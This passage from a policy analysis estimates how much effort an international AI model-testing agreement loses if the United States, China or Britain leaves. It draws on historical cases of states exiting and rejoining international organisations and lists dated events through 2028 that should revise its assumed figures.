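| Extra effort by other members | 10.5 to 14.5 units |

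The estimate depends more on what the American government does at home than on the fate of the institution, which political scientists have studied most. This is partly because of the assumption that the United States supplies half the effort, but that assumption would have to be very wrong to reverse the ranking. A government trying to limit the damage might therefore do better to persuade American officials to keep testing than to save the secretariat.

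The choice of counterfactual matters just as much. If the comparison were with an enthusiastic American government that supplied 60 units, the loss would be 22.5 instead of 12.5, and the extra 10 would come from the change of government.

The inputs also aren't independent. Worsening rivalry could lead the United States to cut its own effort, China to leave and Europe to hesitate, all in the same year. This makes the high-loss case more likely than it would be if the inputs were independent.

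Converting lost effort into added risk also requires knowing how much the effort reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If the full 100 units would cut the chance of a serious accident from 10 to 5 per cent, and every unit counted equally, losing 12.5 units would raise that chance by about 0.6 percentage points. The increase would be larger if the lost tests were the ones most likely to find a dangerous flaw.

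### Whether the leaver comes back

Economically powerful states returned after 53 of the 108 departures that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas classified. The United States rejoined six of the 12 organisations it left between 1919 and 2011, but usually took a long time to do so.

| Organisation | Exit announced | Returned | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
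| INTERPOL | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |

The median time to return is 14 years, so the fact that half of them return offers little reassurance for an estimate that ends in 2029.

Some recent returns have been much faster. President Biden took the United States back into the Paris Agreement less than four months after it had legally left, and rejoined UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council. But he never returned to the Iran deal, the Trans-Pacific Partnership or the Open Skies Treaty. This may be partly because a president could rejoin the Paris Agreement with a signature, while returning to the trade agreement required approval from Congress and returning to the Iran deal required Iran's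 consent. A former member would be more likely to return to an AI agreement that it could rejoin by simple notice.

Rivalry can lead a state to rejoin an organization as well as to leave it. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, one reason the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 was to keep China from gaining more influence over global standards in its absence. The same motive could apply to standards for testing AI. But the second Trump administration soon announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again, so other governments may reasonably treat a return as temporary.

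In the LMU interview, Heinkelmann-Wild said a full reversal was unlikely even under a Democratic president. He argued that power is shifting towards China and the Global South, that the United States has to share control of institutions that have become more influential, and that younger Americans in both parties are more sceptical of these institutions.

A new president will take office in January 2029, 11 months before the example ends. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States rejoins that year, and rejoining would recover half of the lost effort, the expected loss falls from 12.5 units to about 11. In an estimate that ran to 2039, the chance of rejoining would be one of the most important inputs.

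### The same exercise for China and the United Kingdom

The regression is less reliable for other countries because it includes only American exits. It also accounts only for whether the departing country is essential, so it would treat Britain and China alike if neither was. The other steps still work, again with assumed figures for effort.

| Leaver | Coverage if everyone else stays | Central loss of effort | Range |
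|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 12.5 units | 0 to 32 |
| China | 85% | 8 units | 1 to 20 |
| United Kingdom | More than 90% | 1.5 units | 0 to 4 |

If China leaves, we assume that it cuts its own 20 units of effort by a fifth, a loss of 4. The United States then cuts its effort by a tenth, a loss of 5, because American officials no longer want to slow their developers down while China is outside the agreement. Other members add 1 unit. More of the loss comes from the American reaction than from China's own cut, so the estimate depends most on how the United States would respond. The estimated loss would be much larger if the agreement capped development instead of organising tests.

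A British exit would reduce coverage only slightly but would take away some expertise. Assume that Britain supplies 6 units and cuts 2, while other members cut 1 and replace 1.5. The best base rate is von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that an average member's exit makes no detectable difference to whether an organisation survives. But eight states left UNIDO in the five years after Britain did, which is a reason not to set the knock-on effect at zero. If British officials ran the agreement's tests and meetings, the loss could be well above this range, as the halt in the American declaration on military AI suggests.

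### How far to trust the estimate

The ranges above are assumed, so they aren't statistical confidence intervals. The effect of an American exit could fall outside them.

The historical evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because one scholar coded both sets of outcomes and only 16 institutions failed. Heinkelmann-Wild's longer list adds cases, but they are all American exits, so they can't show how institutions respond when another leading state leaves.

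The time periods don't match either. The 2021 draft compared institutions over the ten years before and after an exit, while the example covers only three years, on the assumption that an AI institution can lose its relevance faster than an ordinary one. If that is wrong, a 30 per cent chance of failure by 2029 is too high.

Changes in AI capability may also quickly make the estimate out of date. Finke, for example, assumes that American models will stay around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China caught up, the United States might no longer be essential to a testing agreement, and the corrected chance that the agreement holds would rise from 5 to 27 per cent. But a cap on development would become harder to maintain, because China could take the lead as soon as it stopped complying. Anyone using this method should redo the coverage figures at least once a year.

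### What should change the estimate, and when

Some events over the next few years will test the assumptions directly. The adjustments below are also judgements, but setting them in advance makes it harder to explain away a result that contradicts the assumptions.

- **31 December 2026.** The latest American withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect. If other governments have replaced most of the American money by the end of 2027, the central figure for extra effort should rise from 2 units to 3. If several cut their own payments, it should fall to 1.
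- **May 2027.** The UN's Global Dialogue on AI meets in New York for the last session in its present mandate. If at least 20 states, including several major powers, accept outside inspection without waiting for the United States, the chance of failure should fall from 30 to 20 per cent, which would cut the expected loss to about 11 units. If governments let the Dialogue lapse, the chance should rise to 40 per cent and the loss to about 13.5. Another general statement should change nothing.
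- **23 November 2027.** The year that Guterres set for a global framework ends. A text that China and the EU accept, with independent oversight, would be evidence that states will take on real obligations without American leadership. If they make those obligations conditional on the United States joining, the assumed cuts by other members are probably too small.
- **End of 2027.** By then it should be clearer whether American developers are still giving the government early access to their models. If they have stopped and nothing has replaced the arrangement, the American cut should move to its high value of 20 units, which would raise the central loss to 22.5.
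- **November 2028.** Americans elect a new president. A winner who has promised to rejoin AI agreements would justify raising the chance of return in 2029 from 20 per cent to perhaps 40. One who has promised to stay out would justify cutting it to 5.
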